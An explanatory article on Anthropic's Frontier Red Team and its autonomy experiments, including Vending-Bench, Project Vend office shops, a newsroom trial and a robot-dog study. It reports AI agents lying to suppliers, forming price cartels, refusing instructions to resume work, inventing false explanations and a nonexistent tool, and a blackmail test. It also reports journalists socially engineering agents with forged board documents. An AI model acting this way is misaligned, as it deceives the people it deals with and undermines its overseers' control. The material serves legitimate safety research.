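# Logan Graham on experiments in AI autonomy, including Project Vend

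## Logan Graham and the reasons for testing AI autonomy

Logan Graham is a machine-learning researcher who leads the Frontier Red Team at Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models. His team tries to find out what each new Claude model can do, what harm people could do with it, and what harm it might do on its own. Part of this work concerns autonomy, which is how long and how widely an AI system can act without a person directing or approving its steps. The team's best-known autonomy experiment is Project Vend, which Anthropic began in 2025 with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company. Claude models managed small shops for real customers and at first lost money. Graham has talked about the project only briefly, mostly in interviews with CBS News and the Wall Street Journal in late 2025. The detailed accounts come from Anthropic and Andon Labs, and they include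 some arguments that he did not make in his interviews.

In the biography he filed with Congress, Graham lists a bachelor's degree in economics from the University of British Columbia and a doctorate in engineering science from Oxford, where he was a Rhodes Scholar and wrote his thesis on causality and interpretability in machine learning. From July 2020 to July 2022 he was a special adviser to the prime minister at 10 Downing Street. He describes himself as the lead adviser there on artificial intelligence and the writer of the UK's National AI Strategy. He says he became head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team in November 2022, though the team seems to have taken its present shape later. In *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, a statement from after July 2023, Anthropic credited its early red teaming to a former UK government official, presumably Graham, who was still "launching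 a new research team".

In the same biography he describes his job as "evaluating and enhancing advanced capabilities of AI models". The two tasks are hard to separate, because a team that wants to know what a model could do at its best has to help it perform at its best. People who look for dangerous abilities therefore also spend time drawing them out.

### The Frontier Red Team

Red teaming means trying to make a system fail or misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. In an ordinary security red team, staff attack their own organisation as outsiders would, so that it can repair whatever they break. In *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models*, a Fortune profile by Goldman (2025), Graham explained that his team's job is to protect outsiders from the company's own products, rather than the company from outsiders. Its members ask what someone who wanted to cause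 harm could do with a model, and what models will be able to do next year that they cannot do now.

The team's public blog lists three fields of work: cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. For cybersecurity, the team entered Claude in hacking contests designed for people, where it often placed in the top quarter but trailed the best human teams on the hardest problems. For biosecurity, researchers check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The work on autonomous systems covers Project Vend and an experiment with a robot dog. By late 2026, Anthropic's page about the group, *Frontier Red Team*, listed national security in place of biosecurity. Goldman counted about 15 researchers on the team in 2025, including a bioengineer and three physicists. Graham told her that the quality he most wanted in a recruit was "craftiness".

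Anthropic uses the team's results in its responsible scaling policy, under which it adds safeguards as models approach dangerous abilities. In 2025 the team's assessments led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 as a precaution. It tightened security around the model and blocked questions that might help someone build a chemical or nuclear weapon. According to Goldman, the description of that level also includes early signs of autonomy.

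In 2025 the team was part of Anthropic's policy division, under the co-founder Jack Clark, while the company's other safety and security teams reported to its technical leadership. Comparable groups at OpenAI and Google DeepMind are also closer to security and research. Clark called the arrangement a "very intentional decision". He wanted the team's evidence to guide public debate as well as the company's own choices. The placement came with a duty to publish. Graham told Goldman that, as far as he knew, only his team had the job of both uncovering such dangers quickly and making them public.

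In March 2026 Anthropic moved the team into a new Anthropic Institute, again under Clark, along with its researchers on economics and the social effects of AI. A separate Public Policy organisation, with its own head, now promotes the company's positions on matters such as export controls. On paper, at least, this partly separates the people who gather evidence from those who use it to lobby.

### What an agent is

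An agent is an AI model that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps. A model that answers the question "which snacks sell well in offices?" is not acting as an agent, but it becomes one when somebody gives it a budget, an email tool and the instruction to make a profit from a fridge. *Project Vend*, Anthropic's June 2025 account of its first shop, describes such an agent, which staff nicknamed Claudius. It could search the web, write to wholesalers, chat with customers and change prices.

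Autonomy comes in degrees. An agent that drafts an order for a manager to approve has less autonomy than one that places the order itself. Claudius had a good deal of autonomy, but people still reviewed its purchase requests, stepped in when it got stuck and carried the goods, according to CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*.

An agent's performance depends partly on its scaffolding, which is the prompts, tools, memory and procedures that engineers build around the model. The first Claudius, for example, had no customer database. This makes tests harder to interpret, because a poor result may come from a weak model or from poor scaffolding. Scaffolding also helps make up for the limits of the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at one time. Several weeks of messages and sales would not have fit in that window, so Claudius had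 a tool for keeping notes on things like its cash balance.

Models also hallucinate, meaning they present false information as fact. Graham gave CBS News an example from the shop. When an employee asked about an order, Claudius invited the employee to the eighth floor and said it could be recognised by its blue blazer and red tie. Anderson Cooper, the interviewer, asked how software could come to think this. Graham said his team was working on questions like that, "but we just genuinely don't know".

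### The argument for "weird experiments"

Graham put his case for testing autonomy most clearly in that November 2025 interview with the CBS programme 60 Minutes. When Cooper asked how much autonomy concerned him, Graham said that you would want a model to build your company and make you a billion dollars, but you would not want to wake up one day and find that it had also "locked you out of the company". He proposed to start measuring autonomous abilities and "to run as many weird experiments as possible and see what happens".

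To earn a billion dollars with little supervision, an agent needs control of bank accounts, passwords and contracts, and the ability to plan over months and get round people who stand in its way. An agent with all of that would need no further skill to shut out its owner. Graham applied the same reasoning to biology in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, the main report from the same programme. He said that the abilities that would help make a biological weapon are usually the ones that would help make a vaccine.

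In its account of the first shop, Anthropic goes further than Graham did on television. It says that an agent that reliably makes money could finance criminals, and that more capable systems might later have their own reasons to acquire resources without human oversight.

A score on a test of long tasks helps show whether an agent could lock the owner out. To learn whether it would, someone has to give an agent the passwords and watch how it behaves. Graham did not draw this distinction between ability and behavior in the interview, but it explains why he asked for odd experiments as well as measurements.

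It also explains the choice of a shop. In Joanna Stern's Wall Street Journal story of December 2025, republished by the Greek outlet To Vima, Graham said that his team chose a vending machine because it is the simplest real-world version of a business, where "things go in, things go out and you pay for them". In its own account, Anthropic gives more economic reasons. A model is worth much more if it can work for days or weeks without help, and a small shop is an inexpensive way to test that. A model that failed to run one would be unlikely to manage anything larger.

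Experiments such as letting an AI run a shop that sells at a loss matter only if models keep improving, and Graham has said he expects them to. He told Goldman that he was "AGI-pilled" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), meaning that he believes AI models will keep getting better, and that people who choose to join his team probably believe this more than most. He told Stern that he expected Claudius, or a model like it, to one day be able to "make you a lot of money".

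Graham's argument also depends on realistic trials revealing behaviour that ordinary tests miss, a premise readers must partly infer from his remarks. He told CBS News that the shop had shown "exactly why models fall down in the real world". He came closer to stating the premise in July 2026, in Fox Business' *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards*, where he warned that threats which appear only in research today might turn up in real use, and said that models already "do weird things sometimes in deployments in real companies". Yet in the same interview he said it was most important to test early, before agents reach the real world, which would not help if surprises came only with real use. His position is consistent on the weaker assumption that a small trial with real customers and low stakes uncovers some of what wide use would uncover later.

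Finally, early knowledge has to be useful to someone, and Graham has said that it is. He told Goldman that his team takes the risks seriously "so that we can find the fastest path to mitigating risks", and on Fox Business he pointed to a 2026 programme that gave cyber defenders early access to a powerful model so that they could repair their systems first. In that case, many defenders acted on the warning, and their job was already to find and patch weak systems. It is less clear who would act on a warning about agents that run companies.

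In 2026 Graham spoke about a wider range of risks. On Fox Business he listed stealing money, lying to users and self-improvement among the things his team studies, and he worried that models might improve themselves faster than people could keep track of. He called the technology "a sort of intelligence of its own" and said it calls for the kind of care one might take with humans. In the job notice *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)*, which describes the team's plans for 2026, Anthropic asks for engineers who will build autonomous systems as examples of a possible adversary and then build defensive agents to beat them.

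Graham also appears to enjoy using autonomous AI. Mesh's *Logan Graham*, a profile on a contact-management site, reproduces undated posts under his name. In one he writes that "autonomy, bio reasoning, and cyber skills are coming fast". In another he says that after a few weeks with the model Claude Opus 4.5 he had stopped thinking of it as a model and thought of it "more like an autonomous collaborator". These are second-hand copies that may be inaccurate, so they deserve only light weight.

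### Objections

A team that publicises the dangers of its employer's products invites suspicion that it does so for the publicity. Jen Weedon, who teaches at Columbia University and studies red teaming, told Goldman that placing the team under policy probably gives Anthropic leverage in Washington and "shows how security and safety talk doubles as strategy". Wendy Anderson, a former Defense Department staffer, made a similar point approvingly. She said companies that put safety at the core of their strategy earn credibility with regulators, help to write the rules and get the most valuable contracts. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia was harsher, accusing Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of frightening lawmakers into rules that would hurt competitors. Amodei called this "an outrageous lie".

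In his reply, Clark concedes part of the charge. He expects the team's work to lead eventually to "a far larger market for AI systems", though he says safety is the primary motive. Graham answers that the public needs to know about the risks.

Later evidence gives the critics some support. In its job notice Anthropic asks the team's engineers to turn findings into "compelling demonstrations" for policymakers and the public. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reposted a remark by a member of another Anthropic team, who said the point of a well-known test was "to have something to describe to policymakers". In that test Claude, facing shutdown in a fictional company, blackmailed an employee. When the Wall Street Journal let Claudius run a machine in its newsroom, the blogger Ploum (2025), in *Prepare for That Stupid World*, called the resulting story "pure advertising" for both companies.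 In Ploum's view the comedy leaves the audience thinking that AI is flawed but endearing and only needs improvement. Graham himself took the newsroom's results in a similar way, as a list of things to fix. In September 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that sceptics still saw the industry's warnings as a way to make its products seem all-powerful.

None of this makes a finding false, but it does mean that a funny failure is weak evidence of candour, since publishing one does the company little harm. Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, proposed a harder test to Goldman, namely whether Anthropic will put its business interests second when its own policy team raises a legitimate national security concern. He said nobody could know the answer yet.

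Other critics doubt the danger itself. Goldman cites Yann LeCun, then a chief scientist at Meta, who thought catastrophic risks were overblown and the models of the day "dumber than a cat". Clark answered that scores on the team's hardest tests kept rising, and that nobody could have gamed those tests because Anthropic had never published them. That also meant outsiders could not check them. Later evidence supports Clark, at least on computer security. In April 2026, according to Graham on Fox Business, Anthropic first saw a model that could attack weaknesses in a user's computer or phone.

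Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, whom Goldman quotes from the Wall Street Journal, raises the objection most relevant to Graham's programme. He thinks that no method exists for testing such systems safely and effectively. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, supports Russell's view on one point. By then, Claude scored too high on most of the company's autonomy tests for them to be informative. To judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate the work of junior researchers, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Within months of Graham's call on television for measurement, the tests were becoming too easy to measure Claude's progress. Weird experiments avoid this problem, but there is no agreed way to score them. In July 2026, Graham called for the industry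 and government to work out common testing standards, which reads as an admission that those standards did not yet exist.

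## Controlled tests: a simulated shop and a robot dog

Before Claude managed a real fridge in Anthropic's office, Andon Labs built a simulated vending machine business in which it could score models. It could give any model the same money and the same market, and repeat the test as often as it liked. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the simulation and its first results. Models already did well at short, hard tasks, and the two researchers wanted to know whether a model could keep an easy job going for months.

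### How Vending-Bench works

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for a machine with twelve slots. It uses a search engine to find wholesalers, orders by email and waits a few days for delivery. It cannot touch the machine, so it sends instructions to a second AI agent, which stands in for a human worker and can stock the slots, set prices and collect the cash. Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time.

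GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, writes the wholesalers' replies, using real information about their companies. A formula uses the price, product variety, season, weather and day of the week to calculate what customers buy.

In most runs the agent sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its own history (a token is a word or part of one). It has a notepad and two databases for anything older. A run lasts 2,000 messages, or ends early if the agent cannot pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score is net worth, which is cash plus the wholesale value of unsold stock. Each model had five runs. One person also did the job for five hours through a chat window, with no more preparation than the models had.

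Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with an average of $2,218, followed by OpenAI's o3-mini with $907 and the person with $844. The other seven models averaged less than the person, and four of them ended with less than they started with. Results varied widely between runs. Sonnet's worst run ended at $476, and only three of its five runs made a profit, so those three must have averaged more than $3,300. The person ran the shop only once, so we can't tell how much their results would vary, but they thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however many times they tried.

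Limited memory was probably not the main cause of the failures. Sonnet stopped selling an average of 51 days after its context window filled up. When Backlund and Petersson varied the size of a smaller model's context window, the versions with more memory did worse.

The usual cause was a small misunderstanding about deliveries. A wholesaler's email gave an arrival date, and on the morning of that date the agent assumed the goods had already arrived, although they might come later in the day. When it told its helper to stock the machine, the helper reported an error. A person would have checked again in the afternoon, but the agents often tried to solve a problem that did not exist, and few of them recovered.

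### The email to the FBI

The story Graham told on 60 Minutes comes from the shortest of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's five runs in Vending-Bench, which lasted about 18 simulated days. CBS News called the agent Claudius, but the run took place before the office shop opened.

It began with the delivery mistake, which left the agent with an empty machine. The agent had also misread the rules and assumed that the business would fail after ten days without sales, when the real condition was ten days of unpaid fees. It looked for a support team and wrote to an executive team about a "critical system failure", though neither team existed, and then announced that it was closing the business. The simulation kept running and charging the $2 fee, which the agent took for theft. It complained to "all departments", then addressed an email to the FBI's internet crime centre reporting an "ongoing automated cyber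 financial crime".

The agent received an automatic message to continue its mission and refused, saying the business was dead and the matter now belonged to law enforcement. As the message kept coming, the agent's replies grew stranger. One imitated an entry in a federal crime database, another cited the laws of physics, and the last was blank.

The agent used its email tool to send the emails, but the simulation kept them from reaching the FBI. CBS News's statement that they were never actually sent is true only in that sense. In the paper, the instruction to resume, which CBS News attributes to "administrators", is a standard reminder that appears whenever the model fails to use a tool, so nobody was there to explain the mistake.

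Graham told Cooper that the model "has a sense of moral responsibility". The exchange was light, and Cooper laughed, so it may be unfair to treat the remark as a considered view. The model's false belief does not refute the remark, though, because a person who mistakenly reports a theft may still be acting from conscience.

Other runs that went wrong over the same deliveries provide better evidence. The o3-mini agent began typing its commands as ordinary text and achieved nothing for about 1,300 messages. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its money. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked for its goods only once, before they arrived. After they arrived, it accused the supplier of keeping its payment and demanded $30,926.50 within one second. If Sonnet's email shows moral responsibility, then so does Haiku's, even though Haiku was threatening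 a supplier that had done nothing wrong.

The simpler reading, that each agent misjudged its situation and then compounded the error, fits all four cases. Indignation was only one form this took. By its own count, Sonnet still had $476, enough to pay the fee for almost eight months. For anyone who shares Graham's fear of being locked out of the company, the worry is that an agent with a false belief refused an instruction to go back to work.

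### From confusion to deception

Andon Labs has since replaced the test with a harder one, *Vending-Bench 2*. It covers a simulated year, and the score is the agent's bank balance at the end. Some suppliers now overcharge or try bait-and-switch tactics, deliveries run late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The agent also gets better tools for notes and reminders. In a second version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can trade, make deals or undercut one another.

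According to Andon Labs, the best models now keep working at a steady rate all year and find good prices, either by bargaining or by changing suppliers. The best score has risen by roughly $820 a month. Andon Labs' September post, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), also describes how the newest models behaved while earning their scores. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

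| Model | Average final balance | Conduct reported by Andon Labs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected cartels |

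The lies could be elaborate. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had actually paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower amounts for months. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and the competitor matched that price.

Claude models have behaved this way for much of 2026, though not steadily. In February, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had organised a price cartel in the Arena and sent rivals to expensive suppliers. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that the model still joined cartels, though less often, and earned less than its predecessors. Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) called the next model "a step back toward the earlier models". TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*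 reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces with rivals and paid customers a total of $8.54 in refunds over six Arena games. It also identified price fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, but later proposed similar arrangements anyway. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, Anthropic had announced in July that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among recent models. Both findings can be true, since a model that is honest in most tests may still lie in a long one that rewards only profit.

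The simulations only partly support the claim that agents have gone from being cheated to cheating. In the first version, the agents failed mainly through misunderstandings, and gullibility was the weakness of the office shop that followed. Some of the change comes from the test itself, because the second version gave models more people to deceive and more reason to do it. Its instructions say that the agent "will be judged solely on your bank account balance". The rest comes from differences between the models, since GPT-6 Astra worked under the same instructions, told no lies and earned the most.

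Andon Labs found the lies by reading the models' reasoning, notes and emails, since a final bank balance would not have revealed them. That method is slower than comparing balances and depends more on the reader's judgement. *AutoVend* (2026), which presents a newer simulation of vending across many sites, argues that final results explain little about why agents succeed or fail.

### A robot dog

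Agents in Vending-Bench act only through software. In August 2025 Anthropic ran an experiment with robots, which the Frontier Red Team's site presents as a natural next step after the shop. *Project Fetch* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how eight Anthropic researchers and engineers, none of them robotics experts, spent a day trying to make robot dogs fetch beach balls. The organisers picked four at random to work with Claude, and the other four worked without it.

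The teams first drove the robots with the manufacturer's controller. Next they had to connect their own computers to the robot's camera and its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and write a program to steer the robot. In the last phase the robot had to find and fetch the ball by itself.

The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks that both completed, Claude's team needed about half the time. Its greatest advantage was in connecting to the hardware. The team without Claude believed a false claim online, gave up on the easiest method and was still stuck at lunch. The organisers eventually gave it a hint, so its total of six slightly overstates what it achieved unaided.

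The team without Claude was faster at writing its steering program and working out where the robot was. Claude's team wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects. It also told its robot to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot and switch it off. Neither team got a robot to fetch the ball on its own, though Claude's team came close.

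Only one team worked with Claude and one without, so a single quick or stubborn member could account for much of the difference. Anthropic acknowledges the small sample and adds that its staff use Claude every day, so the team without it was working without a familiar tool. The difference would probably have been smaller among people new to AI.

The experiment measured how much Claude helps people, not how well it works alone. Anthropic argued that it was still relevant to autonomy because models can often soon do alone what they now help people do. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, tested this in a second phase ten months later. Claude Opus 4.1, the model from the first experiment, had been unable to do the tasks alone and had got stuck connecting to the robot. Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, took 9 minutes and 35 seconds to finish the four tasks that both human teams had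 completed. The team with Claude had needed 181 minutes and the team without it 361. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved the model's commands.

Anthropic's prediction held for connecting, steering and finding the ball, but failed for fetching. Opus 4.7 could get the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but could not control it well enough to bring it back. People driving the robot by hand could do this after some practice, because they watched the ball drift and corrected their next move. Ilie and colleagues ran three trials with similar times, so the speed is unlikely to be due to chance. They did not repeat the test with people using Opus 4.7, so it is unclear how much a human partner would still add.

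### Measuring autonomy in hours

The evaluation nonprofit METR uses a more general measure called the time horizon. Its researchers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and find the length of task that a model completes half the time. A ten-hour horizon means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that would take a person ten hours, however long the model itself takes. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models were improving rapidly at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities were becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that horizons doubled every four months on METR's original chart,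 and that some abilities have kept growing exponentially on the new one, which adds much longer tasks.

METR's time horizon and Vending-Bench measure different kinds of autonomy. METR's longer tasks are difficult, while running the simulated shop involves a long series of easy decisions in which an early mistake can spoil everything after it. The time horizon is also based on a 50% chance of success, which would be too low for managing a shop.

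The rate of growth is more certain than the number of hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a consistent error in the human times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a ten-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 4 and 23 hours.

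METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgement, where they did worse. Models designed AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Developers can train models intensively on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but it can't check whether a new line of research is worth pursuing.

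Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, examined how well such scores carry over to ordinary work. He compared time-horizon estimates based on METR's chart with figures from OpenAI and Google on AI use inside the two companies. At a success rate of 80%, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from Naam's method, because the estimates are extrapolations rather than METR's own measurements, but he plausibly attributes the rest to real work being much messier than a benchmark.

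Andon Labs had already learned this from running real vending machines, where it met "real-world messiness" that the first version of its simulation lacked. It then added the dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands to the simulation.

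## Trials with real customers in offices and a newsroom

Project Vend began with a small refrigerator in Anthropic's San Francisco office. For about a month in the spring of 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it as a shop, with baskets on top for extra stock and an iPad where customers paid. Under its instructions, Claude was the owner, had to earn a profit from popular products, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

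### The first month

Claudius's customers were Anthropic employees, who wrote to it on Slack. Anthropic explains that Andon Labs' staff stocked the fridge and charged Claudius by the hour. They also played the wholesalers without telling Claudius, whose email tool could not send real emails. The supply side was therefore partly simulated, though the customers and goods were real.

Claudius did parts of the job well. When an employee asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers. When another suggested taking orders in advance for unusual goods, it announced a "Custom Concierge" service. Employees tried to make it misbehave as soon as they could chat with it, but it refused to order sensitive items or explain how to make harmful substances.

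Claudius was much worse at making money. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. A six-pack costs $15 online in the United States, so accepting would have earned the shop $85 before delivery and labour. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind, apparently treating the offer as a suggestion about what to stock.

An employee asked Claudius for a tungsten cube as a joke, and others then wanted them too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost. It then bought a large batch to sell for less than it had paid, and gave one cube away. The purchase caused the steepest fall in the shop's value.

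Customers also talked Claudius into handing out discount codes, and others used the codes to lower prices it had already quoted them. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when staff were 99% of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the codes, but it was offering them again within days. For a while it told people to pay into a Venmo account it had made up. It raised a price because of high demand only once. It also kept selling Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free.

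Graham told CBS News that the shop had "lost quite a bit of money" because employees kept scamming it. A member of his team got $200 out of Claudius by saying that it had already promised a discount. Scams explain only some of the failures, because Claudius also served honest customers poorly. Nobody deceived it about the Irn-Bru or the Coke Zero, and it could have looked up the price of tungsten.

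Anthropic blamed weak scaffolding and Claude's training as a helpful assistant, which made it too willing to say yes. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) supports the second explanation with a larger sample. By then Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI and related firms, run by six models, and had made over $14,000 in sales to more than 500 customers. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in to help.

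In the worst case, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 sold store credit for $1 per $50. A customer asked for $50,000 of credit, and the agent let him use some of that credit to pay the $1,000 price. During the same promotion, it agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. After someone questioned the finances, it asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders, which prevented most of the losses.

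Models from other companies were just as prone to pleasing customers. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 described a tool it did not have for filling Amazon shopping carts, and kept insisting the tool was real when an Andon Labs employee threatened to shut the agent down. Andon Labs found that in nearly all the deception it saw, an agent invented something to satisfy a customer.

The same report is relevant to Graham's fear of an agent that locks its owner out. Andon Labs looked for power-seeking and found no agent that refused maintenance or shutdown, or tried to collect sensitive information. This is mildly reassuring, but these agents sell cars for a dollar, and Graham was worried about more capable ones.

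### The blue blazer

On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, during the first phase, Claudius mentioned a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, but nobody named Sarah worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight, it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the cartoon.

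The next morning Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing the blue blazer and red tie that Graham later described on television. Employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes. Claudius became alarmed and tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security staff. The agent in Andon Labs' simulation had similarly tried to contact the FBI.

Then Claudius noticed that the date was 1 April. Its notes recorded a meeting with security that never took place, in which it was told that someone had altered it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. It gave this false explanation to the puzzled employees and went back to work.

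Anthropic suggested that the deceptions in the set-up might have played a part, since Claudius's instructions mentioned email but it was talking to people on Slack. In June 2025, Anthropic said it did not understand what had triggered the episode, and Graham's team still had no explanation when he spoke to CBS News that November. The episode shows a weakness in his plan for weird experiments. Andon Labs can rerun its simulation with one detail changed, but nobody can repeat a month of office conversation to find out which message triggered Claudius's behavior.

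Anthropic did not claim that many agents would have such crises, but it warned that if businesses came to rely on agents built on similar models, those agents might go wrong for the same reasons at the same time. The second phase produced a small example of this kind of shared failure.

### A chief executive for Claudius

In December 2025 Anthropic reported that the shop was doing much better. Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 had replaced the original model, and the business had added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Few weeks still had a negative profit margin.

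Claudius also had better tools. It could look up past dealings with customers, see what it had paid for each item and check suppliers' prices in a web browser. Payment links let it collect money before it placed an order. It still could not pay for anything itself, so a person had to approve every purchase.

Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was that Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both were more realistic. Customers did not always welcome the higher prices. Graham showed CBS News a message from an employee annoyed about spending $15 on 120 grams of Swedish Fish, a chewy sweet.

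The most noticeable addition was Seymour Cash, a second agent that acted as chief executive. It set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report to it. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away fell by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the shop more than discounts because the shop gave up the whole price. Seymour refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers, but it approved about eight times as many.

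Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started to make money despite its AI chief executive. The chief executive and Claudius ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. Left alone at night, they sometimes congratulated each other for hours, until their messages were about "eternal transcendence". A third agent, Clothius, which designed and sold custom merchandise, was more useful. Anthropic thinks this was partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

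Graham had described Seymour to CBS News a few weeks earlier. The reporter, not Graham, presented the chief executive as the team's solution to the scams. Graham is quoted as saying that the two agents negotiate and settle on a price, and that the experiment teaches things like how to get a model to plan for the long term "and make some money". The December figures contradict the story's implication that a stricter boss had fixed the shop, but they do not contradict Graham's remarks.

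The improved shop's agents were still easy to fool. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price, and both agents favoured it until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. During a vote on the chief executive's name, an employee persuaded Claudius that a colleague called Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the organisers had to step in.

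It is hard to tell what caused the improvement because the models, tools, instructions and number of shops all changed within a few months, and Anthropic says there was no clean break between the phases. Employees also grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals. Anthropic had no comparison shop where it changed one thing at a time, so its ranking of the changes is an informed opinion.

Newer models earn more in Andon Labs' simulation, so the upgrades probably contributed. But the August report describes a lack of profits, even though several of the agents it covers ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and one group already had a chief executive. Neither a newer model nor a chief executive was enough to produce profits, which makes Anthropic's emphasis on tools and procedures somewhat more plausible.

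### The newsroom

By late 2025 Anthropic's employees had largely stopped trying to trick Claudius, so the company looked for other people who would. It lent a machine to Joanna Stern and her colleagues at the Wall Street Journal, as WBUR's *Letting an AI bot run a vending machine* (2025) confirms. Wilkins retells the story in Futurism's *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*. Claudius started with $1,000. At first a person approved its orders, but later it could spend up to $80 at a time without approval.

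Claudius at first told one journalist that it would not order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions. Then the Journal opened the Slack channel to about 70 journalists. After about 140 messages, Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, persuaded Claudius to make everything in the machine free for two hours as an economic experiment. Another staff member convinced it that charging for goods at any time broke the newspaper's rules. Claudius cut its prices to zero and ordered wine, a live fish and the PlayStation. A PlayStation costs several times the $80 limit, so presumably a person approved that order.

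Seymour Cash stepped in and ended the free offer. Long came back with forged documents in which the company's board suspended Seymour's powers and all profit-making sales. Seymour resisted for a while, then gave in, and everything was free again.

Toohey (2025), in *AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering*, reports that the shop was more than $1,000 in the red after three weeks. If that means the shop was in debt, it had also lost its $1,000 starting balance, for a total loss of about $2,000.

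Wilkins quotes Graham as saying that the trial represented "enormous progress". Claudius had made some progress since the first phase. It held out against requests that the earlier version might have granted in a message or two, and the office shops were by then mostly avoiding weekly losses. But those gains came from dealing with honest customers. The newsroom trial tested whether Claudius could resist determined liars, and it clearly failed.

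The trial is also a poor measure of progress. Anthropic says the journalists tested the set-ups from both phases, while Wilkins describes Claudius and Seymour as starting together. If Anthropic is right, the older version may have caused some of the loss. Separate figures for the two versions would have been the best evidence for Graham's claim, but neither Anthropic nor Wilkins gives any.

Graham's forecast that Claudius or a model like it would one day make "a lot of money" has no date, so a single bankruptcy can't refute it. Wilkins objects that "one day" is not today, and that the technology is "woefully underdeveloped for real-world economic tasks". That description fits this shop but goes too far as a judgement on all economic work, because 70 journalists were trying to ruin the shop, which few vending machines face. But forged instructions from senior management are a common kind of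 business fraud, and an agent that falls for them can't safely handle money.

Ordinary security is part of the remedy. In August 2025, Andon Labs reported that people had copied the Slack profile of one of its employees and got an agent to agree to resell MacBooks for $5 each. The agent couldn't tell the impostors from the employee because the software showed it only users' names. No laptops were sold, because a person still had to confirm the purchase.

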